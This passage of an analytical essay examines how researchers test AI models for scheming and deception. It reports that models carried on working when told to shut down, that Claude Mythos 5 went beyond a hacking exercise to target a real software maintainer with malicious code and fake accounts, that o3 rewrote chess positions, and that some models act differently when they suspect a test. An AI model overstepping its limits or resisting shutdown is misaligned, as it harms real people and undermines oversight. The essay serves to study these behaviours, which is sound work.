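Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has repeated several of these mistakes, including relying on anecdotes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had pretended to be a blind person so that a worker hired online would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Many retellings omit that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model. Since OpenAI didn't publish the full exchange, nobody outside the company can tell how much the researcher prompted the lie.

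Another mistake is the lack of suitable controls. In a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did, as we would also expect if they were just following instructions. A study of cheating at chess defined hacks to include unexpected moves because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, but they might also just be bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept that study's main finding about OpenAI's o3, which is that it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 percent of its games.

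Summerfield and colleagues also argue that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Suppose a model is told to finish a set of problems no matter what, then told to shut down, and it sometimes carries on working, which seems like self-preservation. They suggest repeating the test with a harmless conflict, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If the model were just as inconsistent, the original result would reflect how it handles conflicting instructions rather than a desire to survive. A model that ignores a shutdown command for this reason could still do damage, but the remedy might be clearer instructions.

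### When one failure is enough

Researchers who run such tests can reply that the need for a control depends on the claim. They need one to show that a model tends to deceive, because the right instructions can make a model do almost anything. A single demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of some elaborate deception, if the behavior is too complicated to occur by chance. If a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, one violation refutes the claim, and no control is necessary.

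This is a good defense of stress tests, provided the violation is real and not, for example, an honest mistake about the facts. It doesn't support claims about mechanism, since many different processes could lead a model to break a rule.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models with words such as "pretend" and "understand". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. A defender of these words can accept the comparison and reply that the character's apparent beliefs and aims still matter for safety, much as Sofroniew and colleagues argue about Claude's emotions. Strategic deception is also hard to define without mentioning beliefs, since it involves trying to make someone believe something the deceiver does not.

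This justifies using mental terms for the character, but it leaves open how the network produces the character's behavior.

### Playing a liar

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how the same ambiguity affects attempts to build a deception detector, which would warn people when a model is trying to mislead them. They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its body shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues want to detect the poker player's kind of deception, because a model capable of it might also deceive the people testing it.

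Observers can find it difficult to tell which kind of deception they are seeing. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, then play in the garden. Perhaps it intended to fool its owner, or it has learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the learned habit is the better explanation. Shkolnikov's experiment with Amy follows the same logic.

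A language model that appears to deceive may also be playing a part. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used test of honesty, the model is a secret agent guarding documents, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer as a thriller scene, describing its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins before assuring the President that all was well. This is a lie by the test's criteria. But Gemini may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to fool the person who wrote the prompt.

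Smith and colleagues give some evidence for this interpretation. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always did. Larger and newer models also tended to rate most of the MASK prompts as unlikely to come from real users, though asking about realism may have made that judgment more likely. The stock-trading scenario may also elicit role-play, since it gives the model a name, a job and colleagues.

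A different kind of prompt seemed to change what Gemini believed. After reading that it was Qwen, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even when the researchers invited it to stop role-playing, so its false statements about its identity might have been honest mistakes.

These ambiguities undermine tests of deception detectors, because the tests need examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Suppose a test contains 100 responses labeled deceptive, but in 60 of them the model was only playing a part. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag only the other 40 and appear to miss most of the deception. The test would wrongly favor a detector that flags all 100 because it reacts to any falsehood, even one spoken by a character.

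Researchers could restrict the test to cases in which the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues think that labeling cases as deceptive on this basis is generally sound for current models. But a detector could then succeed by recognizing words about deception, and researchers would not know whether it could detect deception by a model that didn't write down its plan.

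### A real target

If the role-play explanation is right, a model misleads people because it takes them for characters in an exercise, so convincing evidence that they are real should make it stop. An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to test this.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world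 harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Fake accounts are useful only if someone believes they're real, and creating them took a series of coordinated steps, so bad luck in sampling can't plausibly explain the behavior. Role-play might explain it, because Mythos had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

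In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos continue. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

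After about four additions, Mythos usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

A prohibition in the summary usually stopped Mythos, which shows that it could act on what the summary contained. Yet information about the victim did not stop it. This counts against the simple version of the role-play explanation, in which Mythos attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. A defender could reply that Mythos sometimes dismissed the evidence, kept treating the maintainer as simulated, and obeyed the prohibition as one of the rules of the game. This version is still possible but much less reassuring, because a model that dismisses such evidence could harm real people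 while role-playing.

### What Mythos knew during the attack

Mythos's answers to the researchers show that it could recognize the harm, but not that it did so while attacking. The researchers' question may have prompted it to work out something it hadn't worked out during the task. Concluding that Mythos knew it was harming someone and carried on regardless would therefore repeat the error of deferred commitment.

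The written reasoning suggests that the models often didn't consider harm. Depending on the model, they reasoned explicitly about it in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked. A model can also have information that it doesn't use. For example, the largest Llama model had information about the coming rhyme at the line break but didn't use it. To find out whether the attacking models likewise had unused information that the maintainer was a real person, researchers would have to look for a representation of that fact during the attack, then strengthen it and see whether the attack stopped.

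When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos directly whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was not. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. But human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. If the file is equally likely in both cases, its Bayes factor is 1, so it is not evidence for either. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favored the view that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would allow the attack to continue.

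Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. In people, the term usually implies that a wish distorts judgment. Mythos shows the same one-sided pattern of errors, but training could also produce it by rewarding the model for finishing tasks. That may strengthen any line of reasoning that lets the model continue, whether or not it has anything like a wish. They suspect that training favored completing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Mythos's training to confirm it. One test would be to make the attack useless for completing the task. If the bad arguments then became rarer, that would suggest that they depend on what the model needs to finish.

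The replay was a simulation, so Mythos may have noticed that nothing was real. A larger test suggests that this isn't the main explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six models in at most 8 percent. In its reasoning, Mythos described the internet services it was using as real more often than as simulated.

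For GPT-6 Astra, the role-play explanation is much more plausible. In 89 percent of runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results it saw were fabricated. Evidence against role-play in one model may therefore not apply to another that behaves similarly.

### What deception probes detect

A probe might detect deception in a model's internal activity, which would avoid the problems of interpreting what the model writes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes for this purpose on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 306 true facts, they told the model that it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant, then supplied the beginning of a reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". This beginning was the same in both cases, so the probes could only detect differences in activity that came from the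 instruction.

They measured success by the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1. The best probe on each test scored as follows:

| Test | Best score |
|---|---|
| New facts in the training format | 1.000 |
| Scenarios in which the same answer is honest or deceptive, depending on the situation | 0.992 |
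| Role-play scenarios in which the honest and deceptive answers differ | 0.706 |

The probes did well when the prompt alone made an answer deceptive, as in their training data. They did much worse when they had to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones in the same situation. They may have learned to recognize prompts that call for deception rather than deception itself. If so, using them as monitors would raise false alarms when a prompt called for deception but the model answered honestly.

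Model size is another possible explanation for the low score. An earlier probe from Apollo Research scored 0.964 on the same role-play scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, and Bajwa and Poesio think larger models may represent deception more clearly. Even the high score is hard to interpret, because Smith and colleagues' objection applies to these scenarios too. A probe that recognizes false statements could separate the answers whether or not the model intended to mislead.

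Bajwa and Poesio also steered the model with the directions their probes had found. In the role-play scenarios, strong steering could make the model more likely to judge that an assistant in a transcript was being deceptive. But when the model wrote its own replies, another model's ratings of their deceptiveness changed by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. These directions seem more involved in recognizing deception than in committing it. By contrast, steering with Claude's "desperate" vector changed how often Claude cheated.

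A better test would use examples in which researchers had already varied what the recipient knew. If a model conceals a fact from someone it could mislead but admits it to someone who already knows, there is some reason to label the concealment strategic. A probe that responded to this concealment, but not to fiction or to honest answers given despite an incentive to lie, would be much more convincing.

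### Whether it will mislead again

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely it is to mislead people again, how much harm that would do and what would prevent it. It can often answer these questions without knowing whether the model deceives as a person does. For two possible mechanisms, the probability of further deception is

P(misleads) = P(mechanism 1) × P(misleads | mechanism 1) + P(mechanism 2) × P(misleads | mechanism 2)

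Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70 percent chance that a model imitates characters from familiar stories and a 30 percent chance that it conceals facts by human-like steps. If it would mislead people 20 percent of the time in either case, learning which mechanism it uses would not change the 20 percent estimate.

Now suppose the company wants to use the model for an unfamiliar kind of work that few stories describe. Imitation might lead to deception 2 percent of the time, and human-like steps might still lead to it 20 percent of the time. The expected rate is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 7.4 percent, but the actual rate is either 2 or 20 percent. The mechanism matters in this case because it affects what the model will do where nobody has tested it, which past behavior alone may not settle.

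It is most important to establish whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. A model that conceals things out of fixed habit should do so as often in tests as in real use, whereas a strategic deceiver might avoid doing so when it suspects a test. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in the simulated exercises, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. They also advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated, since Mythos said that real people were simulated.

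An imperfect detector can also be useful without revealing a mechanism. Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive, and a detector flags 90 percent of deceptive responses and 5 percent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 90 deceptive ones and 4,995 honest ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged responses are deceptive, so a flag is a poor reason to accuse the model of lying. But reviewers who read only the flagged responses would find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones while reading about 5 percent of the total.

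The claim that a model deceives by the same steps as a person requires evidence about the model's internal activity. In the stock-trading scenario, researchers would first need to find where the model represents what Amy knows. They could then copy that activity from a run in which she knows about the tip into one in which she doesn't. If the model then admitted the tip, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, its representation of Amy's knowledge would help cause its concealment.

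Researchers who claim that a model deceives through the same mechanism as people would have to specify which kind of human deception they mean. Someone who answers "fine" when a colleague asks how they are may be speaking from habit, without considering what the colleague will believe, while someone who falsifies accounts has usually thought about who will read them. Evidence that a model shares the mechanism behind the polite answer would do little to establish whether it could plan a fraud as a person does.
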